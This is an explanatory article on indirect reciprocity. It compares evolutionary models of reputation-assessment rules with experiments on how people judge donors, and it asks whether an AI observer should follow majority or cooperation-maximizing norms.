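# Should an AI judge reputations by the rules most people hold or by the rules that sustain most cooperation?

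## How a reputation is judged: donors, recipients and assessment rules

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which people help others partly to earn or keep a good reputation, and third parties return the help. Biologists and economists use it to explain why people give up something to help strangers they may never meet again. It requires observers who see how one person treats another and then think better or worse of the person who acted. Observers use an assessment rule, also called a social norm in the modelling literature, to assign that person a good or bad reputation for each act. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act as observers too, because users describe to them what a colleague or friend did and ask whether it was right.

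Suppose that Alice and Bob work in the same restaurant. Alice often dodges her night shifts for selfish reasons, and her colleagues dislike her for it. One evening she asks Bob to cover a shift, and he either agrees or refuses. A colleague who overheard them describes the scene to an AI and asks what to think of Bob. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, told this story, without the AI, to 200 people in Japan and asked them how reliable and likeable Bob was and whether they sympathized with him. The same people also rated Bob in a version where Alice worked hard and was always willing to step in for others. Bob has the same choices in both versions, and assessment rules differ on whether Alice's record should affect what people think of him.

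### The donation game

In this theory, Bob is the donor, Alice is the recipient, and the colleague or the AI is the observer. Theorists simplify the encounter to the donation game, in which the donor either cooperates by helping or defects by refusing. When the donor helps, the donor loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, where *b* > *c* > 0. When the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) sets *b* at 3 and *c* at 1 in several of its calculations. With those values, covering the shift leaves Bob 1 worse off and Alice 3 better off, a net gain of 2. But if the decision has no further consequences, Bob and everyone else in his position do better to refuse, and then nobody gets a shift covered.

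In most models, three strategies compete. Some players always help, some never help, and discriminators help only recipients they regard as good. Players tend to copy others who earn more, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. Without discriminators, players who never help always earn more than those who always help, because they receive as much help and give none. Discriminators withhold help from players with a bad reputation, so refusing to help can lose a player more than it saves.

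Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated the value of a good reputation. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, that all players share one opinion of each person, and that a donor's new reputation depends only on the latest act and on who the recipient was. In each game a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. A player with a good reputation receives *b* in each turn as a recipient, until their next turn as a donor, when they are assessed again. Players average one turn as a recipient before that happens, so a good reputation is worth exactly *b* more than a bad one. A donor who helps a well-regarded recipient therefore gives up *c* to gain *b*, and comes out ahead unless errors cancel the difference.

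Discriminating is a way of acting, which is separate from judging. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the action rule, which a donor uses to decide whether to help, from the assessment rule, which an observer uses to judge the donor afterwards. The colleague who asks the AI about Bob wants an assessment.

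### Four assessment rules

Four rules dominate the literature. Each cell of the table gives the reputation that the donor has after the act.

| Assessment rule | Good recipient, donor helps | Good recipient, donor refuses | Bad recipient, donor helps | Bad recipient, donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
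| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The two columns for a good recipient are the same in every row. If Alice were a reliable colleague, an observer using any of the four rules would judge Bob good if he covered the shift and bad if he did not. The rules differ only when the recipient is bad. The two cells for a bad recipient can each be good or bad, and the four rules cover all four combinations. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore identify each rule by those two cells alone.

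Bob's case, with Alice as the shirker, falls in the two right-hand columns. Under image scoring, he earns a good reputation by agreeing to cover her shift and a bad one by refusing, just as he would if Alice had a good reputation. Under simple standing, he has a good reputation either way. Under stern judging, he earns a good reputation by refusing and a bad one by agreeing, because Alice did not deserve help. Under shunning, he gets a bad reputation whatever he answers.

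An observer may judge the same act differently on different occasions. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) write an assessment rule as four probabilities of a good reputation, one for each column. Image scoring is (1, 0, 1, 0) and stern judging is (1, 0, 0, 1). If an observer approved of Bob's refusal seven times out of ten, the last probability would be 0.7, between image scoring's 0 and stern judging's 1.

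The economist Sugden described a standing rule in 1986, and Kandori proposed a forerunner of stern judging in 1992. Image scoring comes from Nowak and Sigmund's work in 1998. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, gave stern judging its name because it combines unfailing punishment with quick forgiveness. A donor loses a good reputation after one wrong move and regains it after one right move.

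Theorists call refusing to help a recipient who has a bad reputation "justified defection". The donor keeps a good reputation after such a refusal under simple standing and stern judging, but not under image scoring or shunning. Theorists call the refusal justified because penalising it can make cooperation collapse. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses a recipient with a bad reputation is following his strategy, but he loses his own good reputation. Other discriminators then refuse him and lose theirs. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, call this the "Scoring dilemma". A few accidental failures to help are enough to start the chain, and it can end with everybody refusing everybody.

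To escape the dilemma an observer has to know more than the act. Theorists sort rules by how much more:

- Under a first-order rule the observer needs only the donor's act. Image scoring is first-order.
- Under a second-order rule the observer also needs the recipient's reputation. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning are second-order.
- Under a third-order rule the observer needs the donor's previous reputation as well.

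Under staying, a third-order rule, the observer judges as under image scoring when the recipient is good and leaves the donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient is bad. If Alice's reputation is bad, Bob keeps the reputation he had before she asked, good or bad, whether he agrees or refuses. Sasaki and colleagues present staying as a way to abstain from judgement, arguing that observers find cases with a bad recipient hard and may regret either verdict. An AI could also abstain from judging Bob.

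With two acts and two reputations, there are 4 possible first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa paired each third-order rule with each of the 16 ways a donor can act based on the two players' reputations, and searched all 4,096 pairs for those that sustain cooperation stably when reputations are public. They found eight, known as the leading eight. In all of them, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. The eight include simple standing, stern judging and staying, but not image scoring or shunning.

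### Errors and disagreement

Most of these models include two kinds of error. An execution error occurs when a donor means to help but fails to, as when Bob agrees to cover the shift and then falls ill. Modellers usually assume that a donor who means to refuse never helps by mistake, because refusing takes no resources. An assessment error occurs when an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes, for example because of a memory lapse. Some models add a perception error, in which the observer misperceives what the donor did.

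Pires and colleagues set the execution and assessment error rates at 1 per cent each. A donor who means to help a good recipient then gets a good reputation with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9802. The second product covers the case where the donor fails to help but the observer mistakenly assigns a good reputation anyway. By the same arithmetic, if Bob means to help Alice under stern judging, he has just under a 2 per cent chance of getting a good reputation, because that requires exactly one of the two errors to occur.

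How much harm an error does depends on how people form opinions. Under public assessment, everyone shares one opinion of each person, even if it is wrong, as if a central authority had announced it. An online marketplace that publishes one rating for each seller comes close to this. Under private assessment, observers form their own opinions and may disagree, even if they all judge by the same rule.

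Suppose that two cooks both use stern judging, but one of them wrongly remembers Alice as a reliable colleague. Bob refuses to help Alice. The cook who remembers correctly thinks well of Bob for refusing, while the other thinks he let down a good colleague. They now disagree about Bob as well as Alice, and they will disagree again about the next person who helps or refuses Bob.

Schmid and colleagues measured this effect in simulations of 90 players who judged privately and misperceived 5 per cent of the acts they saw. A third of the players followed standing, which is another of the leading eight rules, and the rest either always helped or never did. The followers of standing judged one another bad 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with zero when nobody misperceived anything. A 5 per cent error rate cannot produce that figure directly, but early disagreements led to later ones.

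Most real groups lie between the two extremes. Kawakatsu and colleagues model a population in which the members of each group agree among themselves but the groups may differ, as the kitchen staff and the waiters might about Bob. In the model of Pires and colleagues, opinions spread by gossip. In each round, one randomly chosen player adopts the opinions of another. The chance that two players disagree about a third is multiplied by e<sup>−t</sup>, where *t* is the number of rounds divided by the size of the population. After as many rounds as there are people, about 37 per cent of the original disagreement remains.

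### An AI as the observer

A user who asks a chatbot whether a colleague was right to refuse a favour puts the AI in the observer's role. Pires and colleagues point in general terms to advice, content moderation and AI-assisted governance as areas where large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may come to affect people's reputations. Bob's problem would arise for a moderation system if a user curtly turned away a known troll, and for a tool that summarises reviews if some reviewers complained that a landlord had rejected a tenant with a history of unpaid rent.

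Researchers have begun to put language models in this position deliberately. Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them short descriptions in which one person helped another or refused to, often with money or food. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to answer "good" or "bad". *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports a similar test of two models, using encounters in which one player faces two others at once. Such tests show a model's assessment rule, but not how far people adopt its judgments. In their calculations, Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same model and adopts its opinion, and they acknowledge that few studies have examined whether users do so when they judge acts of cooperation.

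They also observe that developers do not design language models to follow a particular assessment rule. The rule is a by-product of training. A developer who wanted to choose one would have at least two candidates. The majority rule of assessment is the rule that most members of the relevant human group hold, as measured by their judgements. The cooperation-maximizing rule is the one that yields the highest long-run share of interactions in which the donor helps, under a given model and set of assumptions.

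The rules most people hold may not be the ones that sustain the most cooperation. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reports that, among second-order rules, stern judging promotes the most cooperation in standard models with public reputations. But people do not simply judge as the theory recommends, and Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, describe earlier experiments as mixed on whether people take the recipient's reputation into account. An AI that hears about Bob may therefore have to choose between the verdict his colleagues would give and one that would get more shifts covered if everyone adopted the rule behind it. Which rule should it apply? And who needs to approve that rule: the user, the developer, or the people who, like Bob, have to live with the resulting reputation?

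## The rules that sustain most cooperation in evolutionary models

When theorists call one assessment rule better than another, they may mean that players who act differently cannot invade a population that uses it, that groups with the rule outcompete groups with other rules, or that people who judge by it help one another more often in the long run. Only the last property defines the rule that sustains most cooperation. When reputations are public, stern judging does well by all three standards. Simple standing also resists invaders, but it yields less cooperation in many of the models.

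### Stability against invaders

To test whether a rule is stable, modellers start with a population in which everyone judges by that rule and acts the same way, then add a few players who act differently. If the newcomers earn less than everyone else, nobody has a reason to copy them and they die out. Ohtsuki and Iwasa applied this test to their 4,096 pairs of assessment rule and behaviour, allowing for errors. They also required a high level of cooperation. Otherwise, a population in which nobody ever helps would pass, since a lone helper there gives something up and gets nothing back.

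Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, list the eight successful pairs side by side. A third-order rule consists of eight verdicts, one for each combination of the donor's act, the donor's earlier reputation and the recipient's reputation. Five of these verdicts are the same throughout the leading eight:

- A donor who helps a good recipient is good, whatever the donor's earlier reputation (two verdicts).
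- A donor who refuses a good recipient is bad, whatever the donor's earlier reputation (two verdicts).
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good (one verdict).

The other three verdicts are on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

Under the five fixed verdicts, people keep a good reputation by helping each other and lose it by refusing to help someone who has one. Others can then refuse to help the offender without harming their own reputations, and the offender can recover by helping someone in good standing. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) reports that under the leading eight, cooperation approaches 100 per cent as errors become rare.

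Stern judging and simple standing both pass the test, although they give Bob different reputations if he covers Alice's shift. A developer who wanted only a stable rule could choose either.

A stability test starts from a population that already uses a rule, so it cannot show how that rule would become common. In simulations of 50 players with private assessment, Murase and Hilbe found that the rule called simple standing hardly ever displaced players who never help, although earlier work had shown that simple standing is evolutionarily stable.

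Sasaki and colleagues calculated when cooperation can start if assessment is public. In a very large population of players who never help, discriminators can take over only if they exceed a minimum share. That share is the same under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and it is at least *c*/*b*, or a fifth when help is worth five times its cost. Under simple standing and stern judging, players who never help earn a good reputation by refusing one another, and discriminators then help them. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators lose their own good reputation by refusing these players. Staying avoids both problems because nobody's reputation changes in an encounter with a bad recipient. Under staying, even a very small share of discriminators can take over if assessment errors are rare.

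### Competition between groups

Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition between 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one of the 256 third-order rules, and each person had one of the 16 possible ways of acting on reputations. In every generation, each person met every other member of the tribe once, as donor or recipient. Members then copied the behaviour of others in their tribe, favouring those with higher payoffs.

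Pairs of tribes occasionally came into conflict. The loser's rule then moved towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe replaced members of the losing one. Each simulation began with random rules and behaviour and ran for 9,000 generations before the researchers recorded the next 1,000. They ran 500 simulations for each value of *b*.

The tribes converged on stern judging, even though they could have settled on a rule that also took account of the donor's earlier reputation. Pacheco and colleagues also tried different ways of deciding conflicts between tribes. In one version the tribe with the higher average payoff won, and in another the tribes fought a war of attrition in which richer tribes tended to hold out longer. These changes affected how fast the tribes converged but not which rule they converged on.

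Each act of help adds *b* − *c* to a tribe's total payoff, so tribes whose members help more are richer and tend to win. Competition between groups therefore favours much the same rules as the cooperation index does. But a successful rule also has to keep working when newcomers arrive with other habits, and Pacheco and colleagues suggest that this robustness partly explains the success of stern judging.

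Their result depends on every member of a tribe having the same rule and the same opinion of everyone else. They don't explain how people come to share a rule, beyond suggesting that education might lead to it, and they call the transfer of single verdicts between tribes artificial. When Murase and Hilbe divided populations into groups whose members had their own rules and formed their own opinions, a different one of the leading eight rules did best. Under that rule, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient, so Bob could cover Alice's shift without harming his reputation.

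### The cooperation index

Even under a stable rule, behaviour in a population of limited size keeps changing because players sometimes copy someone who earns less or try something new. Over a long period, the population may pass through phases in which nearly everyone discriminates, nearly everyone helps or nearly everyone refuses. In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) therefore calculate the share of encounters that end in help in each phase, then average these shares, weighted by the time the population spends in each phase. They call this average, which lies between 0 and 1, the cooperation index.

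The cooperation index was calculated for all 16 second-order rules in populations of 5 to 130 people, a range that includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. The 16 rules reduce to 10 if those that differ only in which reputation is labelled "good" are counted as the same. Of these 10, only stern judging, simple standing, shunning and image scoring had an index noticeably above zero. Stern judging had the highest index at every population size.

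Shunning shows that a population can resist invaders without cooperating much. No other way of acting has an advantage in a population of discriminators who judge by shunning. But most of them have a bad reputation, so they usually refuse to help one another.

The model also includes players who help the bad and refuse the good. Under stern judging, the population spends about half its time in phases when everyone acts this way. During these phases, it cooperates just as much as when everyone is a discriminator. People help one another and remain "bad" because the two labels have swapped meanings, and the index counts their help regardless of their labels.

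### Simple and complex rules

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether cooperation increases when observers and donors consider the recipient's previous reputation as well as the current one. This gives 65,536 possible rules for judging and 256 ways of acting. They simulated populations of 50 under these rules, with *b* at 5, *c* at 1 and error rates of 1 per cent.

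They measured a rule's complexity by counting the conditions in the shortest logical statement of when a donor is good. Image scoring has one condition: the donor helped. Simple standing has two: the donor helped, or the recipient is bad. Stern judging has four: the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad. The most complex rules have 32.

Under stern judging, the cooperation index was above 0.9, and none of the more complex rules did better. Only about 130 of the 65,536 rules (about 0.2 per cent) exceeded 0.9. The result held when more complicated strategies had higher costs for players, and it changed little with population size or the ratio of benefit to cost.

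Simple standing and three others of the leading eight did much worse once players had these additional ways of acting. The successful rules shared a pattern for cases where the recipient's reputation had been the same on the last two occasions. If the recipient was good, a donor became good by helping and bad by refusing. If the recipient was bad, a good donor kept a good reputation by refusing and lost it by helping.

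Four of the leading eight fit this pattern. Murase and Hilbe's list shows that they are the four under which a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. Under the rules that sustain the most cooperation in this larger set of rules and strategies, Bob would therefore get a bad reputation if he covered Alice's shift.

### From a rule to a score

Pires and colleagues use a similar method to score rules, including the ones they extracted from language models. They assume that everyone judges by the same rule and follows one of the three usual strategies. Their calculation has four steps.

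Pires and colleagues assume that reputations change much faster than strategies, so they hold the mix of strategies constant while players repeatedly judge one another. For each mix, they calculate the probability *r*<sub>s</sub> that a player with strategy *s* has a good reputation. If *g*<sub>s</sub> is the probability that the next judgment of such a player will be good, *r*<sub>s</sub> changes at the rate *g*<sub>s</sub> − *r*<sub>s</sub> and stops changing when it equals *g*<sub>s</sub>.

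A strategy's payoff is *bR* − *cD*, where *R* is the probability of receiving help as a recipient and *D* is the probability of giving it as a donor. Only discriminators consider reputations when deciding whether to help, so a good reputation is worth more when discriminators are more common.

One player then compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>), where Δ is how much more the other player earns. The probability is 50 per cent if they earn the same, 73 per cent if the other player earns 1 more, and 27 per cent if the other player earns 1 less. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random instead, so a strategy that has died out can return.

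The last step is to calculate the index. A population of 100 players with three strategies can have 5,151 different mixes. The imitation probabilities determine how often the population moves from one mix to another, and therefore the share of time it spends in each over the long run. For each mix, Pires and colleagues multiply that share by the frequency of help, then add up the results.

With 100 players, *b* at five times *c*, and both error rates at 1 per cent, the paper's index is about 0.96 for stern judging, 0.75 for simple standing, 0.51 for image scoring and 0.24 for shunning. The index cannot exceed 0.99, because one in a hundred attempts to help fails. These scores apply to public assessment. When assessment is private, cooperation under stern judging almost disappears. The Methods section misprints stern judging as (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0, 1).

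Stern judging also sustains the most cooperation in the 2016 calculations by Santos and colleagues, followed by simple standing. But shunning generally beats image scoring in their model, while Pires and colleagues found the reverse. The two models differ in their error rates, the strategies they allow and how often players experiment. Santos and colleagues report that frequent experimentation favours image scoring, which may explain part of the difference.

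### How many discriminators have a good name

A short calculation helps to explain the scores. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and that assessment is public. Let *r* be the share of players with a good reputation. A donor meets a good recipient with probability *r*, means to help, and gets a good reputation with probability *P*<sub>GC</sub>. The donor meets a bad recipient with probability 1 − *r*, refuses, and gets a good reputation with probability *P*<sub>BD</sub>. Once reputations have settled,

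*r* = *r* × *P*<sub>GC</sub> + (1 − *r*) × *P*<sub>BD</sub>

and therefore

*r* = *P*<sub>BD</sub> / (1 − *P*<sub>GC</sub> + *P*<sub>BD</sub>).

With both error rates at 0.01, *P*<sub>GC</sub> is 0.9802 under all four rules. Under stern judging and simple standing, observers judge refusing a bad recipient as good unless they make a mistake, so *P*<sub>BD</sub> is 0.99 and *r* is 0.99/1.0098, or about 0.98. Under image scoring and shunning, observers judge the same refusal as good only by mistake, so *P*<sub>BD</sub> is 0.01 and *r* is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34.

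With the same small error rates, 2 per cent of people have a bad name under stern judging or simple standing, compared with 66 per cent under image scoring or shunning. Under the latter two rules, a discriminator with a bad name has to meet a good recipient to regain a good name, and few recipients are good. Discriminators end up helping in about 33 per cent of their encounters under those rules, and in about 97 per cent under stern judging or simple standing.

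### Unconditional helpers and free riders

Stern judging has a higher index than simple standing (0.96 against 0.75) because strategies other than discriminating can spread. If everyone were always a discriminator, the two indices would be the same. The table shows the probability of a good reputation for a discriminator, and for a single player who always helps or never helps in a population of discriminators. These values come from the formulas of Pires and colleagues, with both error rates at 0.01. The last column gives their reported index.

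| Assessment rule | Discriminators | One player who always helps | One player who never helps | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Under simple standing, a player who always helps has the same reputation as a discriminator. Her only disadvantage is that she also helps the 2 per cent of people with a bad reputation. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, she earns about 0.02 less than a discriminator, who earns nearly 4. A discriminator who compares payoffs with her will copy her 49.5 per cent of the time. Unconditional helpers can therefore replace most of the discriminators by chance alone.

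Free riders do badly as long as there are enough discriminators to refuse them. In a population of only discriminators and unconditional helpers, a free rider starts to earn more than an unconditional helper when discriminators fall below about 21 per cent. Others then copy the free rider, and cooperation breaks down until discriminators recover. Santos and colleagues (2016) attribute simple standing's lower cooperation index in small populations to its leniency towards unconditional helpers.

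Under stern judging, the unconditional helper loses her good reputation each time she helps someone bad. Discriminators then refuse her more often, and her loss from these refusals is almost five times her loss from the additional help she gives. Her total disadvantage is about 0.11, nearly six times what it is under simple standing. Unconditional helpers therefore spread less easily, and free riders have fewer opportunities.

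The two rules differ only in how they judge people who help a recipient with a bad name. Giving those helpers a bad name too accounts for the whole gain from 0.75 to 0.96. Bob would lose his good name for covering Alice's shift, even though the favour helps Alice more than it burdens him. In the model, the reason to judge him harshly is that if others followed his example, too few people would be willing to refuse those who never help.

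In larger populations, chance has less influence on which strategy spreads, and in the 2016 calculations simple standing gradually catches up with stern judging. Those calculations assume that 8 per cent of attempts to help fail. These failures benefit simple standing because they give more people a bad name, so discriminators save more by refusing to help them and gain an advantage over unconditional helpers. Santos and colleagues found that stern judging was the only second-order rule that promoted cooperation in a large population with few errors.

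Unconditional helpers also account for much of the difference in cooperation between image scoring and shunning. Under image scoring, they have far better reputations than discriminators and earn more, so they spread. While they are common, most encounters end in help, but free riders can exploit them. Under shunning, helping a recipient with a bad reputation damages a player's own reputation as much as refusing, so unconditional helpers give up more and gain nothing in return. The population then consists mostly of discriminators who distrust one another or of players who never help.

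These scores can be improved even when reputations are public. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* replaces the usual single judge with a panel that announces one opinion of each person. If the panel has at least two members and announces that a person is good whenever at least one member thinks so, cooperation under shunning can be as high as under stern judging. This tolerant panel doesn't give people a bad reputation for an occasional encounter with a bad recipient, which stops bad reputations from spreading through the population.

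## The rules people actually use

Under stern judging, Bob loses his good reputation if he covers Alice's shift. Most people in the experiments on this question would think well of him for covering it, and they typically rate him as neither good nor bad if he refuses. None of the four standard rules produces this combination of judgments.

### Three scenarios in Japan

For their 2020 study, Yamamoto and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 200 different people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The first used the restaurant story. In the second, a woman asks a neighbour for advice about a problem. The story describes her either as always glad to advise others or as someone who talks about people behind their backs and sometimes forces her opinions on them. The third described a game between anonymous players, in which the recipient had given money to others in either all or none of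 the last five rounds.

Every participant rated the donor in four scenes: helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one. They answered three questions, such as how reliable the donor was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers add up to a score from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The medians below follow from the regression coefficients in the paper.

| Scene | Restaurant | Personal advice | Economic game |
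|---|---|---|---|
| Donor helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Donor refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Donor helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Donor refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Covering a shift for the shirker earned Bob a median score of 12, only 1 less than covering for a reliable colleague. The difference between helping a bad recipient and helping a good one was statistically significant only in the advice scenario. Refusing to help a bad recipient earned a median score at the midpoint in all three experiments.

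Yamamoto and colleagues summarize the pattern as good, bad, good, neutral. It differs from stern judging on both of Bob's choices, but from simple standing and image scoring only on his refusal.

### One peak or two

The median could be 9 even if participants disagreed sharply. Suppose half were image scorers, who think badly of Bob for refusing Alice, and half used simple standing and so think well of him. Their scores would average about 9, although hardly anyone would have given him a 9. A graph of the scores would have peaks at the low and high ends.

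Yamamoto and colleagues found a single peak in the middle of the ratings. In the restaurant scenario, at least half of the participants gave Bob between 9 and 11 for refusing the shirker. If participants had split into two camps, with half judging this refusal as harshly as they judged refusing a good colleague and the rest as kindly as they judged helping a bad one, the middle half of the scores would have ranged from about 6 to about 12.

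The same argument counts against an even mixture of stern judging and shunning, because those rules also disagree about the refusal. A minority could still hold one of the standard rules.

Participants who gave a neutral score may have decided that the refusal was neither good nor bad, or they may not have known what to think. Yamamoto and colleagues don't settle which. Some may have found Bob reliable but hard to like, which would also produce a score near 9. Participants weren't just choosing the middle of every scale, because the same people gave scores well away from the midpoint in other scenes.

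Most of the models have no neutral reputation, so a modeller has to represent a neutral judgement some other way. One option is to give Bob a good reputation with probability 0.5 after he refuses. Another is to leave his reputation as it was. If Bob already has a good reputation among his colleagues, he loses it half the time under the first option but keeps it under the second.

### The donor's own record

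A later experiment helps to choose between the two translations. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, varied the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. Each person had a good reputation, a bad one or none, and the donor either helped or refused, which makes 18 scenes. The researchers collected 1,850 responses in Japan, about 100 for each scene.

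They then grouped the scenes by whether the ratings clustered at the top, at the bottom or around the middle of the scale. The table gives the resulting verdicts. "Neutral" in the first column means a donor without a reputation.

| Donor's reputation beforehand | Donor helps anyone | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Donor refuses any other recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Neutral |
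| Neutral | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Helping raises a donor by one level, within the limits of the scale. Refusing lowers him by one, unless the recipient is bad, in which case his level doesn't change. This would explain Bob's neutral score in the 2020 restaurant story. The story contained nothing about his past, so he would have started as neutral and stayed there. If it had described him as a hard worker, people would probably have thought well of him even after he refused.

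These results favour the translation in which Bob's reputation stays as it was. If there are only two reputations, the pattern matches the leading-eight rule that did best when Murase and Hilbe divided their populations into groups. This rule treats refusals much as staying does, but under staying Bob would gain nothing by helping Alice. Whether people who judge this way can keep cooperation going depends on the model.

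The participants also changed their minds more slowly than observers do in most models. In the 2025 experiment, a well-regarded donor who refused to help a good colleague fell only to a neutral reputation, and a badly regarded donor who helped someone rose only to neutral.

Participants rated the donor after reading the whole story, so the one-level steps come from comparing the donor's description with the later ratings. Some of the approval for a good donor who refused a bad recipient may reflect the opening sentences, which praised the donor's work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't condemn such a refusal than that they endorse it.

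### Reputation against personal experience

In the restaurant story, everyone has the same opinion of Alice, including the participant. In a real restaurant, she might have covered a shift for the colleague who is now judging Bob. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Okada studied such cases in "Direct experience overrides reputation in evaluations of defection in indirect reciprocity" (*Evolution and Human Behavior*, September 2026).

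Rissho University's Japanese-language press release *「世間の評判」より「自分の経験」？* (2026) describes a study in which participants in Japan read stories about restaurant colleagues or neighbours. The researchers varied what people in general thought of the recipient and whether the recipient had helped the participant in the past.

Participants judged a donor's refusal to help more harshly if the recipient had once helped them, and more favourably if she had once refused to help them, even when her reputation conflicted with that experience. They generally approved of donors who helped, whatever the recipient's reputation and whatever their own experience of her.

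Some participants read about a recipient who had a bad reputation and had also refused to help them. They had two reasons to approve of a donor who turned her away, yet they still rated him as neutral. This makes it less likely that the neutral ratings resulted from weak descriptions of the bad recipient. But the same research team ran this test using similar stories, so it adds less evidence than an independent test would.

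Personal experience also seems to matter in games with real payoffs. *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2013 experiment by Molleman, van den Broek and Egas on how personal experience and reputation interact when people decide whether to help.

Two colleagues with identical rules can therefore disagree about Bob because Alice treated them differently. An AI has had no dealings with Alice, while the user who asks about Bob may have had many. If the AI considers only her general reputation, it leaves out the user's own experience with her, and such experience strongly affected participants' judgements of refusals. Yamamoto plans to study settings where people have little direct experience, including online ratings and judgements made with the help of AI.

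### A small penalty for helping the bad

Tateishi and Imada ran the independent test with 604 people in Japan, using an adapted version of the economic game from the 2020 study. They sorted participants into two arbitrary groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Donors and recipients could belong to either group.

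Participants again rated donors who refused a bad recipient as roughly neutral, about 16 points above donors who refused a good one. They also rated donors about 4 points lower for helping a bad recipient than for helping a good one. That difference is in the direction stern judging requires, but it is far too small to turn approval into disapproval.

The recipient's reputation changed ratings of helpers by about 6 points more when helper and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both were outsiders. People may be slightly less impressed by indiscriminate help within their own group, which matters for Bob because he and Alice work together.

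The wording of the question can matter too. Tateishi and Imada describe a 2008 study in which Mashima and Takahashi gave 282 people six stories of this kind. Participants considered helping a bad recipient more generous than helping a good one, but less socially appropriate. An AI that judges by the standards people hold could therefore give different answers to a user who asks whether Bob was generous and one who asks whether he acted properly.

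### When help costs something

In other experiments, participants play the donation game for money, and researchers infer what they think of other players by looking at whom they help. These experiments measure action rules, but they also provide evidence about assessment. If a player learns that someone refused to help a selfish person and helps him anyway, the player seems to have excused the refusal.

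The best-known negative result is from Milinski and colleagues in 2001. As Tateishi and Imada summarize it, 161 people played for 16 rounds, and one person in each group had secret instructions never to help, which gave the other players a good excuse for refusing that person. In one condition, later donors could see whom these players had refused, and in the other, donors could see only that the players had refused someone. Milinski and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in how often later donors refused these players, so the donors behaved like image scorers, who judge a refusal without considering who was refused.

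Swakman and colleagues reached a different result with 160 people in Amsterdam and Groningen. Groups of ten played for 100 rounds, in which a donor could pay 200 points to give a recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In some groups, they could also pick one of those decisions and see what the recipient had known about the other person when making it. This second-order information was free in some of these groups and cost 5 points in others.

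Donors mostly asked about recipients' past refusals, which made up 62.5 per cent of requests when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when they had to pay for it. They tended to help recipients who had refused selfish people, and tended not to help those who had refused helpful people. Information about whom a recipient had helped affected donors less, although they did favour recipients who had helped cooperative players.

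According to Tateishi and Imada's summary, about 40 per cent of players relied only on what the recipient had done. About 30 per cent also used second-order information when it was free, but only 10 per cent did so when it cost 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping. All but one of the players whose choices clearly depended on second-order information responded to information about refusals, as simple standing requires. The other rewarded people for helping cooperators, which Swakman and colleagues regard as a sign of stern judging.

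In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) asked 152 students in Japan to decide whether to help a recipient. Before deciding, the students could choose up to four items of information to uncover for free. Some items showed what the recipient had done in an earlier round, and others showed the record of the person affected by that action. A computer program played all the other roles.

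When students first learned that the recipient had helped someone, who that person was made no difference to them, but it did matter when they first learned of a refusal. The regression indicates that they then helped less if the refused person had a good record, although the caption of the paper's flowchart states the opposite.

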